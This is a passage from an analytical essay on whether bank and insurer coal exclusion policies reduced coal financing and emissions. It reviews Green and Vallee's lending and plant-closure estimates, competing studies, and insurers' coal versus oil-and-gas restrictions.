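Coal executives knew this made them vulnerable. Jimmy Brock, the head of the miner Consol Energy, told a conference in 2020 that many investors concerned about the climate would automatically rule out coal companies. According to S&P Global, he said this was because coal emits more carbon dioxide than gas when burned and has proved easier to replace than oil.

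Many utilities had themselves decided to replace coal, so a bank that refused to lend for their coal plants would have been agreeing with the owners. CenterPoint Energy, an Indiana utility, spent years planning to close a small coal unit called Culley 2, and three long-term plans in a row supported the closure, according to Indiana Public Media's *Environmental advocates decry forcing old coal plants to stay open* (2026). The unit made up less than 1% of the regional grid's generating capacity, and keeping it running would cost $14–18 million in maintenance.

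Metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel, helps separate the effect of substitutes from the effect of profits. Crutchfield's complaint in 2014 covered its price too, and the purchases that Alpha, Arch and Peabody made in 2011 were largely bets on it. Yet most banks' coal exclusion policies exempt it, which they would not do if losses had been the main reason for those policies. The obvious difference is that a power company can switch to gas or wind, whereas a steelmaker with a blast furnace has no cheap replacement for coal. Campaigners also concentrated on power stations, so substitutes may not be the whole reason for the exemption, but it is hard to explain by profits.

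### The boom of 2022

If low profits alone had kept banks away from coal, the banks should have relaxed their policies when profits returned. The energy crisis after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine pushed thermal coal prices to a record. The IEA describes large profits between 2021 and 2023, which gave miners enough cash to buy mines from companies that wanted to leave coal.

Banks and other institutions kept tightening their policies in 2022 despite high profits, and there was no wave of repeals. But IEEFA's counts show that new policies almost stopped that year. High profits may have discouraged some banks from adopting one, or most of the large institutions willing to adopt a policy may already have had one. The counts do not show which explanation is right.

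One reply is that coal's long-run decline still explains why banks kept their policies, because banks care about profits over the life of a loan and few of them expected a wartime price to last. The large fall in thermal coal prices since then gives this some support. In 2025 prices were about 10% lower in Europe and 20% lower in Asia than in 2024, and the IEA says they were getting close to the cost of supplying the coal. A bank that had dropped its policy in 2022 to share in the boom would have missed most of it. But banks can also lend for a year or two, and if they had cared only about profit, they would have had good reason to offer such loans to miners with so much cash. Falling profits therefore better explain why banks were willing to start leaving coal than why they stayed away during the boom.

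The boom also made the banks' policies matter less to the miners, because a company with record earnings, like the imaginary miner at $80 a ton, can repay its old loans and buy new machinery without borrowing. Banks were tightening their rules in the years when miners least needed their loans.

### A decline that the world as a whole did not share

Schwerhoff and Sy report that yearly investment in coal supply, mostly mining, rose from $112 billion in 2019 to $148 billion in 2023. The number of banks lending to coal companies fell from more than 300 in 2018 to fewer than 200 in 2020, but this did not stop miners from spending more. The investment figures count what companies spend regardless of who supplies the money.

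Demand has followed a similar pattern. World coal use grew by 7.7% in 2021, 4.4% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025). It reached a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025, and the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts another record of 8.94 billion for 2026. China burns more than 56% of the total. The same update forecasts that the United States and the European Union together will burn only about 7% in 2026.

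The world figures suggest that coal is not dying everywhere, but they fit the claim that coal was easy for Western banks to give up because it was declining at home. Coal declined most clearly in the places whose banks and insurers adopted most of the policies. China, whose banks have few such policies, burned as much coal in 2025 as in 2024.

Events in 2026 also show how far coal's decline depends on the price of gas. War in the Middle East cut shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and gas prices rose sharply in much of the world. *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (IEA, 2026) reports that power companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and China responded by burning more coal than the IEA had expected. In Korea, where nuclear output was also low, generation from coal was 30% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier. The reverse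 happened in the United States from 2008 to 2016, when cheap gas displaced coal. The IEA expects world coal demand to fall by 0.4% in 2027 if the tensions ease, but says it could rise further if the strait stays largely closed to gas shipments.

The episode suggests that gas is a less dependable substitute than it seemed in 2015, at least for countries that import it by sea. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, so a war cannot raise their running costs in the same way. A bank that stops financing coal because gas is cheap has more reason to reconsider when gas becomes expensive than one that stops because of solar power.

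### Whether data centres have made coal valuable again

Electricity use in the United States is growing again after years of little change. CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) attributes most of the growth to data centres for artificial intelligence. The EIA attributes this year's growth to the commercial sector, which includes data centres, and to a hot summer. Growing demand could help coal by leading power stations to burn more of it or owners to keep old plants open longer.

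The EIA's figures, in which 2026 and 2027 are forecasts, show little lasting effect on the amount burned.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity generation (billion kilowatt-hours) | 4,309 | 4,425 | 4,539 | 4,595 |
| US coal use (million short tons) | 411 | 451 | 419 | 398 |

Coal use rises by 10% in 2025 and falls by 7% in 2026, although electricity generation grows by about 2.6% in both years. The price of gas and the supply of alternatives, rather than new demand, mainly explain the difference. Hodge and Antonio (2026), writing for the EIA, attribute coal's gain in 2025 to cold weather and relatively expensive gas. In the middle of 2026, gas became 9% cheaper for American power companies, even as it became more expensive abroad, and new wind and solar farms met much of the extra demand. The EIA expects companies to add 72 gigawatts of large solar plants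 and 20 gigawatts of wind in 2026 and 2027.

Data center demand has had a clearer effect on plant closures. Rob Gramlich, head of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says owners are extending the lives of many coal plants because new power plants and transmission lines take years to build, according to KUNC's *Coal use increased as data center electricity demand reshaped U.S. power grid* (2026). Owners still plan to retire 13 gigawatts of coal capacity by the end of 2027. In Illinois, the extra demand has so far helped oil and gas more than coal. State reports recommend keeping eleven backup plants that burn oil or gas open until 2033, two or three years longer than planned, but keep the goal of closing four of the state's seven coal plants by 2030, according to NPR Illinois' *AI data centers block pollution and climate efforts in Illinois* (2026).

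The US Department of Energy ordered some of the other extensions, which would not have been necessary if the plants had become valuable to their owners. It used emergency powers to stop CenterPoint from closing Culley 2, which the company had asked permission to shut and had called an "increasingly unreliable asset". *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department issued its seventh order to keep the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan running, although a federal appeals court had struck down an earlier one. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open.

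New demand for electricity may have done more to weaken the political protection that banks got from substitutes. Joe Daniel of RMI, a clean energy research group, criticises the federal orders but accepts that rising demand and equipment shortages have created real concerns about reliability. In 2016 a bank could refuse to finance a coal plant and be fairly sure the utility would build something else in time. In 2026 the replacement may wait years for parts or a grid connection, and a government that wants coal plants to stay open can blame the bank for the delay.

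## Did the bans damage coal, or only follow its decline?

Banks adopted coal exclusion policies while coal was already shrinking in many of their home markets, so the policies did not necessarily cause any later fall in their coal lending. Miners may have asked for fewer loans, or banks may have lost interest in them for ordinary business reasons. The American bank Wells Fargo gave such reasons in its policy, which Green and Vallee reproduce. It noted that coal's share of US electricity had fallen from 50% in 2005 to 30% in 2017, and that an index of the largest listed coal companies had lost more than 90% of its value since 2011. The bank promised to keep reducing its lending to miners, but the only business it firmly ruled out was mountaintop removal, a kind of mining that had shrunk by more than 70% since 2008.

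Green and Vallee tried to measure the policies' effect apart from this decline. Some of their estimates changed over several drafts before the study appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in October 2025.

### Did banks pull back, or did coal companies?

A coal company that wants less debt will borrow less from all its banks, so if it borrows less in a given year from banks with strict policies than from those with lenient ones, the difference must come from the banks. Green and Vallee compared the banks each company had dealt with, year by year, and found that companies raised significantly less from the stricter ones. The difference was large for companies that depended heavily on coal, and too small to distinguish from zero for the others.

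In a simpler comparison, after a bank adopted a coal policy, its yearly coal loans and underwriting fell relative to other banks. The estimated drop was about 31% in the paper's January 2024 draft and about 26% in the September 2024 slides.

These results make it unlikely that borrowers caused the whole fall, but they don't prove that the written policies did. A bank whose managers had already decided to leave coal might have cut its lending without publishing anything. Green and Vallee accept that a policy may come slightly after the change in lending, because the fall in borrowing seems to start in the year before the Paris agreement. A coal company loses the loan either way, but the order matters more to campaigners, who spent years pressing banks to publish policies.

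### Comparing companies that had different banks

A company that loses one bank may find another, so Green and Vallee also examined companies' total borrowing. They gathered data on 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds that 486 coal mining and power companies raised between 2005 and 2021. These companies produce about 75% of the world's coal and own 76% of its coal power capacity.

For each company, they worked out which banks had supplied its debt from 2009 to 2013, before banks began adopting broad coal policies. They combined these shares with the 0-to-1 strength scores they had given to the banks' policies:

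exposure = the sum, over all the company's past banks, of (the bank's share of its past borrowing × the strength of the bank's policy)

For example, a company might have got half its past borrowing from Barclays, whose policy scores 0.93 at its strictest, and a quarter from MUFG, which scores 0.14. The other quarter might have come from a bank with no policy, which scores 0.

exposure = (0.5 × 0.93) + (0.25 × 0.14) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.50

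On average, then, the company's old lenders will refuse half of the financings on Green and Vallee's list once the lenders' policies reach full strength. Exposure in any one year may be lower, because many policies tighten over time. Green and Vallee used the yearly figure to study borrowing and the peak figure to study power plants. A peak exposure of 0.50 is high. The average was 0.18, about a tenth of the companies exceeded 0.54, and at least half had no exposure.

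The old lending shares are useful because a company choosing its banks in 2010 could hardly have known which of them would turn against coal. Green and Vallee could then compare companies in the same country and year. Suppose cheap gas cuts every American miner's borrowing by 30% in 2017, and a miner with strict banks borrows 45% less than before. The comparison removes the shared 30% and attributes only the rest to the policies. It removes the effects of air pollution rules and weak electricity demand too, to the extent that they affect all of a country's coal companies alike. Green and Vallee also compare each company with its own past and with others of similar size, in case small companies everywhere were finding it harder to borrow.

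### How much less the exposed companies borrowed

In Green and Vallee's January 2024 draft, a one standard deviation increase in exposure, which is a typical difference between companies, meant about 20% less new debt a year. In the September slides, the drop was about 15%. The table gives the underlying estimates from both versions as percentages.

| Type of company | Change in yearly debt, January 2024 | Change in yearly debt, September 2024 | Distinguishable from zero? |
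|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −20% | −18% | Yes |
| Miners | −27% | −23% | Yes, but weakly in September |
| Power companies | −7% | −9% | No |
| Small companies | −36% | −33% | Yes |
| Large companies | −14% | −16% | No |
| High share of business in coal | −34% | −33% | Yes |
| Low share of business in coal | −11% | −8% | No |

Most of this fits what Green and Vallee expected. Small companies have fewer banks to turn to, and many policies apply only to companies that earn more than a certain share of their revenue from coal. The result for power companies is more surprising, because banks' policies restrict coal power more than coal mining. They suggest that a power company can borrow to build something other than a coal plant, which most policies allow. A mining company usually has fewer other projects to finance. However, the gap between miners and power companies is small enough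 to be due to chance, so the data support this explanation only loosely.

The 20% is also probably too high, and the lower figure of 15% nearer the truth. Companies raised no new debt in roughly four years out of ten. To keep those years in the calculation, Green and Vallee added one to every amount before taking its logarithm, which makes the percentage depend on the unit of measurement. Counting the same debts in thousands of dollars instead of millions would make it larger. Two of their other estimates avoid most of this problem. A company with one standard deviation more exposure was 5.6% less likely to raise any debt in a given year, and when it did, it raised about 9% less, though this second difference could be due to chance. Together, these estimates imply a fall of about 14%.

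Exposed companies' accounts show the same direction of change, with both long-term debt and total assets falling. But the estimate of the fall in assets rose from 7% in January 2024 to 22% that September, so the evidence that these companies shrank is stronger than the evidence on how much.

### Whether other lenders filled the gap

Green and Vallee found no sign that banks without coal policies replaced the lost loans. Their estimate of the change in exposed companies' borrowing from these banks is slightly negative, and its margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 8%. Exposed companies did not issue noticeably more shares either. The September slides do show more lending by nonbank lenders, but the evidence is weak and the increase was too small to make up the loss.

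Private credit is hard to track, so loans from investment funds might be missing from the data. To check, Green and Vallee read the filings of 38 coal companies listed in the United States, which must disclose important debts. They found 41 transactions that their data had missed, worth $11.9 billion, compared with $836 billion in the data. None of these transactions came only from nonbank lenders. The check is less informative about private companies and companies outside the United States, which disclose much less about their debts.

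One company in the slides, the miner Consol Energy, replaced part of the credit it lost. It had a $400 million credit line from 14 banks, and when the line came up for renewal, nine of them left, including Citibank, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. Those nine had supplied about $280 million. Four of the remaining banks raised their commitments and five new ones joined, including Summit Community Bank and City National Bank of West Virginia. Together they added about $140 million, which brought the new line to $260 million. Consol failed to replace half of what it lost, compared with the three-quarters assumed for the made-up miner. The banks that stepped in were also much smaller than those that left, and might struggle to do the same for many miners at once.

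In 2020, Kevin Ball, the finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, described his company's banks as very supportive. By 2023 he was saying it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding." Thermal coal had just had some of its most profitable years, so weak earnings probably don't explain the change.

### Plants that closed sooner

A fall in borrowing matters for the climate only if it changes how much coal the companies burn. Green and Vallee linked the companies to 4,100 generating units in coal power stations and estimated how exposure changed a unit's chance of closing in a given year. Before 2015, exposure made no measurable difference. Afterwards, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a 41% higher chance of closing. For a unit with a 2% chance of closing, the higher chance would be 2.8%.

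Green and Vallee present the 41% as the gap between exposed and unexposed plants, but on the usual reading of such a model it is the change in that gap since 2015. In the same calculation, exposed plants were about 17% less likely than others to close before 2015, though that difference could be due to chance. Combining the two figures (0.83 × 1.41) makes exposed plants about 18% more likely than others to close after 2015. That is less than half of 41%, but it would still be a meaningful effect on plants that can run for 40 years or more.

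Among the 396 plants with public emissions data, all in the United States, the European Union and Australia, one standard deviation more exposure cut yearly emissions by about 8.5% of their 2014 level. Part of the fall came from closures and part from plants that stayed open. According to the September slides, emissions per unit of electricity did not change, so the open plants were probably running less rather than more cleanly. This is some evidence against the effect Hartzmark and Shue warn about, in which companies short of money run their dirty equipment harder.

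### Why one gigaton is an upper bound

Green and Vallee used the plant results to estimate how much the policies had reduced carbon dioxide emissions worldwide. They estimated how likely a coal plant is to close at each age, and calculated that existing policies had made a plant about 20% more likely to close each year, averaged over the world's coal capacity. To model a world without the policies, in which more plants stay open, they divided the yearly chance of closing by 1.2. By this estimate, the policies prevented about one gigaton (a billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide emissions from 2015 to 2021. They estimated that coal power would have to emit 126 gigatons less by 2050 to keep global warming below 2°C.

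This figure counts everything the closed plants would have emitted, without subtracting the emissions of the plants that replaced them. Suppose a closed plant used to emit 4 million tonnes a year. If wind farms supply its customers instead, the saving is close to 4 million. If the power comes from the average mix of the world's power stations, which emit about half as much per unit as coal plants do, the saving is only 2 million. If another coal plant runs longer, it may be close to nothing. Green and Vallee therefore call their figure an upper bound and suggest halving it. They also left out the emissions saved by plants that stayed open but ran less, which would raise the figure.

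The published article lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatons. Its abstract also refers to emissions "from energy production", whereas the draft's referred to "coal" emissions, so the new figure may already account for some of the emissions from replacement power.

### Where the comparison could mislead

Comparing companies within a country removes the effect of cheap gas only if gas hurt exposed and unexposed companies equally. Cheap gas does more harm to coal companies whose mines are expensive to run. If those companies also tended to borrow from banks that later became strict, Green and Vallee would be attributing some of the damage from cheap gas to the banks.

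To look for such differences, they checked how companies' borrowing was changing before the bans. Between 2009 and 2013, borrowing grew slightly faster at companies that would later be more exposed, the opposite of what we would expect if this objection were right. The difference disappeared once they compared companies of similar size in the same country. This is reassuring for those years, but the check ends before 2015 and 2016, when the largest American miners went bankrupt, so it cannot show whether the clients of strict banks happened to suffer most then.

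The result also depends heavily on a few banks. In the January 2024 draft, ten banks account for about 88% of the weight in the estimate, and the Dutch bank ING alone accounts for 37%. Estimates based on a single bank's clients differ. Clients of Citigroup and Standard Chartered seem to have cut their debt sharply, while those of the Australian bank Westpac seem to have increased theirs.

The comparison also measures only how exposed companies did relative to others in their country. If an exposed power company closes a coal plant and a rival with lenient banks borrows to extend the life of its own plant, the gap between them grows, although the country burns almost as much coal as before.

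Lending that moves between countries is even harder to account for. Banks that stop lending to American miners might lose that business to Asian banks, which then lend more to all of Indonesia's coal companies. Because those companies would all borrow more in the same year, comparing them with one another would show no difference, and the estimate would leave out the extra lending, just as it leaves out the effect of cheap gas in America. Strict banks could therefore damage their own clients without changing the world total.

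Research on government policy suggests that this kind of shift is possible. According to *Financed Emissions and Banks' Lending Portfolios* (Allman, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), Benincasa, Kabas and Ongena (2022) found that where a government's climate policy is stricter, banks lend less to high-carbon companies at home and more to similar companies abroad. The finding concerns laws rather than banks' own policies, but it does show that a bank can cut its lending in one country without cutting its total lending to polluters.

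### Studies that found little or no effect

Several other studies find that banks' climate promises did little. The largest disagreement is over mountaintop removal, which many American banks restricted before they had broader coal policies. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) used differences in when banks adopted these restrictions to test their effect, and found no meaningful changes. Green and Vallee say the study shows that banks apparently failed to follow their own rules.

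Banks also stood to lose almost no business by announcing a restriction, whether or not they followed it carefully. Wells Fargo's policy shows why. Mountaintop mining was already disappearing, and the bank refused loans only to companies "engaged primarily" in it. A large miner with one mountaintop mine among many could still borrow.

Broad climate pledges have a different weakness, since they do not name anything a bank must refuse. Green and Vallee cite Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2023), who found that banks making such pledges did not cut lending to polluting industries more than other banks did. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2022) studied banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals. These banks did shift some lending from polluting companies to cleaner ones, but the polluting companies' emissions did not fall.

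Green and Vallee tested whether general pledges, rather than coal policies, could explain their results. They measured each company's exposure to banks in the Science Based Targets initiative the same way they had measured its exposure to coal policies, then estimated the two effects together. Exposure to coal policies had about the same effect as before, and exposure to the initiative had no clear effect. A bank that promises to reduce the emissions it finances can still decide which clients to keep, whereas loan officers at a bank with a coal policy have to turn down certain deals.

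Operation Choke Point's targets replaced all their lost loans, but this is easy to reconcile with Green and Vallee's results because so few banks took part. *Banking on Coal, Still* (Sondershaus 2024) is harder to reconcile with them because it concerns coal itself. It examines what banks did around Germany's 2020 decision to phase out coal. Compared with other banks, German banks cut their finance for fossil fuels as a whole, but not for coal. In syndicated loan data, they even increased their coal lending more than other banks did, while charging for the extra risk. Worldwide, banks underwrote more for coal companies relative to other fossil fuel companies.

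These results do not directly contradict Green and Vallee, because Sondershaus studies how banks respond to a government's decision, not to their own policies. A government phase-out does not forbid banks to lend, and a published schedule for closing plants may make loans safer because the bank knows how long each plant can earn money. Still, the German results are a reason not to assume that banks will abandon coal when their countries do. They also suggest that some banks will lend to coal at a higher price, which harms coal companies less than a refusal would.

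### New clients, old clients and oil

Allman and colleagues cover oil and gas as well as coal. They followed 233 banks in 40 countries from 2010 to 2023, and calculated the emissions each bank financed through new syndicated loans from the size of the loans and how much the borrowers emit. They then compared how these financed emissions changed after the Paris agreement at banks that had previously lent heavily to energy companies and at banks that had not.

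At the heavy energy lenders, emissions from new loans to energy companies fell by 19.8%, but only among companies that had not borrowed from the same lead bank in the previous five years. The banks took on fewer such companies, and those they took on emitted less. They lent to their established clients much as before, and the researchers found little sign that the banks persuaded these clients to pollute less.

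This seems to conflict with Green and Vallee, who found that exposed coal companies lost most of their lending from longtime banks. The results most likely differ because the two studies group banks differently. Allman and colleagues group them by how much they lent to energy before 2015, so a heavy lender with no coal policy falls in the same group as one with a strict policy. Their energy borrowers also include oil, gas and power companies, so a bank could drop an old coal client but keep so many old oil clients that its total across energy clients hardly changes.

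If so, by 2023 banks had applied only the mildest part of their coal policies, refusing some new clients, to energy as a whole. Vallee has urged banks to go further. Writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute, he reported that coal companies facing strict policies borrowed 25% less than their peers, and argued that similar pressure on oil and gas could bring a significant shift to cleaner energy. He also accepted that private lenders could not deal with climate change without governments. But his own results give a reason to doubt that oil would respond like coal. Large coal companies, which are more like oil majors, also suffered, but apparently less than small ones. In the January 2024 draft, one standard deviation more exposure cut long-term debt by about 20% at large companies and about 33% at small ones.

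## How much business did banks and insurers give up?

Vallee wants banks to press oil and gas companies the way they pressed coal companies, but the banks would lose far more business by doing so. Coal was a small part of most lenders' business, and a common explanation for its weakness is that lenders could therefore drop it with almost no loss. It is harder to show that they dropped coal because it was a small part of their business.

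### Coal's place in the loan book

Green and Vallee used records of syndicated loans and project finance to calculate how much of each bank's lending went to coal companies and how much to the energy industry as a whole.

| Banks that financed coal, 2009 to 2021 | Number | Coal share, average | Coal share, median | Energy share, average | Energy share, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,058 | 11% | 4% | 23% | 11% |
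| Lent coal companies at least $1 billion before 2015 | 224 | 17% | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Adopted a coal policy | 74 | 8% | 6% | 17% | 15% |

A bank can appear in more than one row. Banks with policies had an average coal share of 8%, less than half that of large coal lenders in general, and only about one in ten had a share above 15%. But they lent more to coal in dollar terms, averaging $2.7 billion against $1.3 billion.

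Even 8% probably overstates how much these banks depended on coal. Green and Vallee take their coal companies from Urgewald's list. A company qualifies if it earns at least a fifth of its revenue from coal, or if it is a very large producer or plans to expand. On average, the companies in their sample earned 45% of their revenue from coal. If the same share applied to the banks' loans, coal itself would account for only about 4% of their recorded lending.

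These percentages also leave out most of a bank's assets, such as mortgages, government bonds and loans to small firms. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in assets and has promised companies $100 billion in syndicated loans and project finance, 8% of it to coal companies. If the coal companies have drawn half of their $8 billion, the bank has $4 billion of coal loans on its books, or 0.4% of its assets. The bank could truthfully describe coal as 8% of its large corporate lending or as 0.4% of its balance sheet. The same applies to oil and gas, so a sector can be a tiny share of a bank's balance sheet and still be a substantial share of the lending that a policy would restrict.

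Adopting a coal policy cost banks even less, because those with policies cut their coal finance by only 26–31% relative to other banks. For a bank that started with 8% of its recorded lending in coal, that is a little over 2% of the total. Yet these banks had supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt finance, so a cut that was small for them could seriously damage their clients. This mismatch is smaller for oil and gas companies, which bring banks several times as much business as coal does.

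### Which banks adopted policies

If a small coal business made a policy easy to adopt, banks that did less coal business should have adopted more policies, or stricter ones. Green and Vallee tested which bank characteristics predicted policy strength among the 224 large coal lenders, scoring banks without a policy as zero.

A bank's size, measured by its total lending from 2009 to 2013, alone explains about 27% of the variation in how strong banks' policies were. European banks had stronger policies than others, as did banks with better environmental scores from MSCI, a company that rates firms for investors. All the characteristics together explain about 52%.

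Coal's share of a bank's lending did not help explain how strict its policy was. Adding it to bank size left the explained variation at 27%. The estimated effect was slightly negative at first, as the small-share explanation implies, but far too weak to distinguish from zero. It became positive once Green and Vallee also compared banks with similar environmental scores in the same region, which would mean that banks with more coal had stricter policies. That result only just passes the loosest usual test of statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude that coal's share made no reliable difference. Whether a bank's coal lending had been growing or shrinking before 2014 also made no clear difference.

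The banks with policies therefore probably have a low coal share because they are large. A very large bank lends to so many industries that coal is seldom a big part of its lending. It is also a more obvious target for campaigners and more likely to have the staff to write a detailed policy.

This evidence alone does not rule out the small-share explanation. A bank's size may itself be a measure of how easily it can do without any one industry. A tenth of the 224 banks had put more than 36% of their recorded lending into coal, so the test had a fair chance of finding an effect. But the test compares banks with each other, and the puzzle is why the same bank would give up coal and keep oil and gas. Coal could be too small to matter at nearly all of the banks, and a comparison between them would not show that.

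### Keeping the valuable clients

The financings that banks agreed to refuse suggest that they cared more about particular clients than about coal's total share. The table gives the percentage of banks with policies that will refuse each of several financings from Green and Vallee's list when their rules are at their strictest.

| Financing | For a new client | For an existing client |
|---|---|---|
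| Project finance for a new coal power plant | 96% | 93% |
| Project finance to expand a coal power plant | 74% | 69% |
| Project finance for a new coal mine | 73% | 43% |
| Project finance to expand a coal mine | 59% | 50% |
| General finance for a power company with at least 20% of revenue from coal | 36% | 34% |
| General finance for a mining company with at least 20% of revenue from coal | 34% | 30% |

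Nearly all of these banks will refuse to fund a new coal power station, but few of their clients in Europe or North America still wanted such loans. Only about a third will refuse general finance, which makes up most of coal companies' borrowing, to a company that earns a fifth of its revenue from coal. When asked to fund a new mine, banks are much more likely to refuse a new customer than an existing one. The rules depend on the share of the parent company's revenue that comes from coal in 42% of the policies, and on whether the company has a plan to move away from carbon in 30%. Both conditions make it easier to keep a large, diversified client.

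A large client can be worth far more to a bank than its loans suggest. Take a hypothetical oil company with a $500 million credit line that it never draws. The bank has no loan on its balance sheet and might earn $1 million a year for keeping the line open. Because the bank provides the line, the company may also choose it to underwrite bonds, protect against swings in the oil price and advise on takeovers, for another $10 million a year. A sector can therefore be almost absent from a bank's balance sheet and still matter to its income. A small coal miner that has just come out of bankruptcy is unlikely to buy much beyond the loan.

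NatWest's record is hard to explain by how much of its lending went to each industry. After halving its coal finance, the bank loosened its rules on oil and gas in February 2026, although that sector was less than 1% of its balance sheet and should have been easy to give up. Fees or pressure from clients or politicians may have led to the change, but one bank's record is not enough to tell which mattered. The explanation based on fees and clients fits the wording of the coal policies better than the one based on balance sheets, but it is harder to test because banks seldom publish what they earn from a single industry.

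### Insurers faced the same campaign over both sectors

Insurers offer a better comparison. Insure Our Future, a coalition of campaign groups, has graded about 30 of the largest insurers and reinsurers on coal each year since 2017, and later began grading them on oil and gas too. Because the same campaigners pressed the same companies over both, a difference in how insurers treated coal versus oil and gas is unlikely to come from which companies were pressed.

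Insurers restricted coal before oil and gas, and their coal rules went further. *Within Our Power* (Khan, 2024) includes a scorecard of 30 insurers. Eighteen refused to insure both new coal mines and new coal power plants, while eleven refused to insure new oil and gas fields. The totals for any restriction were closer, at 25 for coal and 23 for oil and gas, but an insurer can be counted in the oil and gas total for a narrow rule, such as refusing firms heavily involved in tar sands, a particularly polluting source of oil.

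The campaign scores each insurer's policies from 0 to 10. In 2024 the 30 companies averaged 2.7 for coal and 1.7 for oil and gas. The French insurer AXA scored 6.4 and 2.2, and Axis Capital of Bermuda scored 6.2 and 1.3. Only Generali of Italy and Sompo of Japan scored higher on oil and gas than on coal, and Sompo's scores were close to the bottom for both. The campaign marks each sector against its own criteria, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

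The gap is clearer in market share. Insurers with coal restrictions had about 6% of the direct insurance market (insurance sold to businesses rather than to other insurers) in 2017, according to Khan. They had 39% by 2022, according to Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022*, and about 41% in 2024. For oil and gas, Khan gives 5% in 2021, 15% in 2022 and just under 20% in both 2023 and 2024. Restrictions covered more of the reinsurance market, around half for coal and 37% for oil and gas in 2024. Coal restrictions therefore covered roughly twice as much of the direct market as oil and gas restrictions did in 2024, with a smaller difference in reinsurance.

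Fortune (2022) reported that the campaign ranked Allianz, AXA and Axis Capital best on coal, but Aviva, Hannover Re and Munich Re best on oil and gas. An insurer's general attitude to climate change evidently did not determine how it treated each fuel. Allianz has since risen to second on oil and gas, behind Generali.

Insurers have slowed their adoption of new restrictions on both coal and oil and gas. The number of insurers with coal exit policies rose from 35 to 41 in 2022 and to 45 in 2023, according to Offshore Technology. Five large insurers adopted oil and gas restrictions in 2021, seven in 2022 and four in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2024). In 2024, among the 30 companies that the campaign grades, the number with coal exit policies and the number with oil and gas restrictions each rose by one. S&P Global quoted a specialist who said that cutting insured companies' emissions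 had been "top of agenda" for executives a few years earlier but no longer was.

### What the premiums were worth

Most large insurers get little income from either coal or oil and gas. Insuramore, a research firm, estimates that insurers worldwide collected about $21 billion in premiums from coal, oil and gas together in 2022. Khan uses Insuramore's figures for 28 leading insurers, which collected $11.3 billion from fossil fuels in 2023, less than 2% of their business on average.

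The 2% figure weakens the claim that coal was easy to drop because it was small. It includes oil and gas, so the average insurer could have given up all three fuels and kept 98% of its premiums. Yet insurers that restrict oil and gas at all hold only a fifth of the direct market, about half the share held by those that restrict coal. A small share of income may be necessary for an insurer to leave an industry, but it clearly isn't enough.

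Some insurers earn much more from fossil fuels than the average. Insurers in the Lloyd's of London market earned up to $2.2 billion a year from them, more than any other group, according to Offshore Technology. Lloyd's scored 0.1 on both coal and oil and gas in 2024. The American insurer AIG, which collects an estimated $500 million or more a year from fossil fuels, scored 1.8 on coal and 1.3 on oil and gas. Axis Capital has a weak policy on oil and gas even though it earns more from insuring renewable energy than from fossil fuels, which should make oil and gas easier to give up.

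The evidence that dependence matters is more systematic for insurers. Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner (2026), in *Insurers' Underwriting Policies*, analysed the scorecards from 2017 to 2023 and found that insurers with a larger share of premiums from fossil fuels were less likely to adopt a coal policy. Green and Vallee looked for this pattern among banks and did not find it. One possible reason is that insurers' business varies more than banks'. A specialist insurer of industrial risks may get most of its premiums from a few industries, whereas a bank big enough to lead large loans usually has clients in many.

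After insurers adopted coal policies, their total premiums did not change noticeably. Their return on assets fell by about half a percentage point, as did their share prices relative to the market in the two days around the announcement, but neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few insurers in the sample, a moderate cost could have gone undetected. Still, these results give no sign that leaving coal cost insurers much. Their reputations may even have improved a little, since the data company RepRisk linked them to fewer environmental incidents after they adopted the policies.

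### Whether insurers really left

Insurance contracts are private, which usually makes it impossible to check whether an insurer keeps its promises. Coal mines in the United States are an exception, because the law requires them to carry liability insurance and state regulators keep the certificates. Through freedom of information requests, Carradori and colleagues obtained certificates from nine states for 698 mines, which produced 79% of American coal between 2014 and the middle of 2024. Of the 56 insurance groups that insured these mines, 12 adopted a coal policy during that time.

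Relative to insurers without policies, the 12 with policies cut the number of mines they covered by 16%, or about 3.7 mines each. Coal output from the mines they covered fell by 66%, or about 3.7 million short tons a quarter. A 2025 version of the study, *Insurers' Carbon Underwriting Policies* (Sautner, Carradori and von Meyerinck), reported the same 16% fall for mines and a 56% fall for coal.

The amount of coal the insurers covered fell by 66% but the number of mines by only 16%, which implies that they gave up some very large mines. The estimates work out to about a million tons a quarter for each lost mine, four times the average for the mines that insurers in the sample covered. A few giant mines can easily sway the tonnage estimate, so the fall in the number of mines is more reliable.

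Insurers might also have dropped some mines simply because they were becoming dangerous or unprofitable. Carradori and colleagues therefore compared insurers that covered the same mine, since all of them would have had a reason to leave if it had become a worse risk. A typical mine had four insurers over the period and about two at any one time. Insurers that adopted a coal policy were 12.7 percentage points less likely to be covering the mine afterwards than those that did not, and the average likelihood was 41%. Most of the drop came within about a year, when the usual one-year contracts ran out. Insurers with stricter policies cut more, and they were quicker to drop general liability cover, which pays for injuries and damage to outsiders, than cover for the miners themselves.

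Other insurers replaced roughly two-thirds of the withdrawn cover, and about 36% of the relationships that ended had no replacement. The unreplaced share is smaller than the three-quarters assumed for the hypothetical coal miner's lost loans. But losing insurance is more serious, because a mine cannot legally operate without it, while a mine that is refused a loan can put off buying new machinery.

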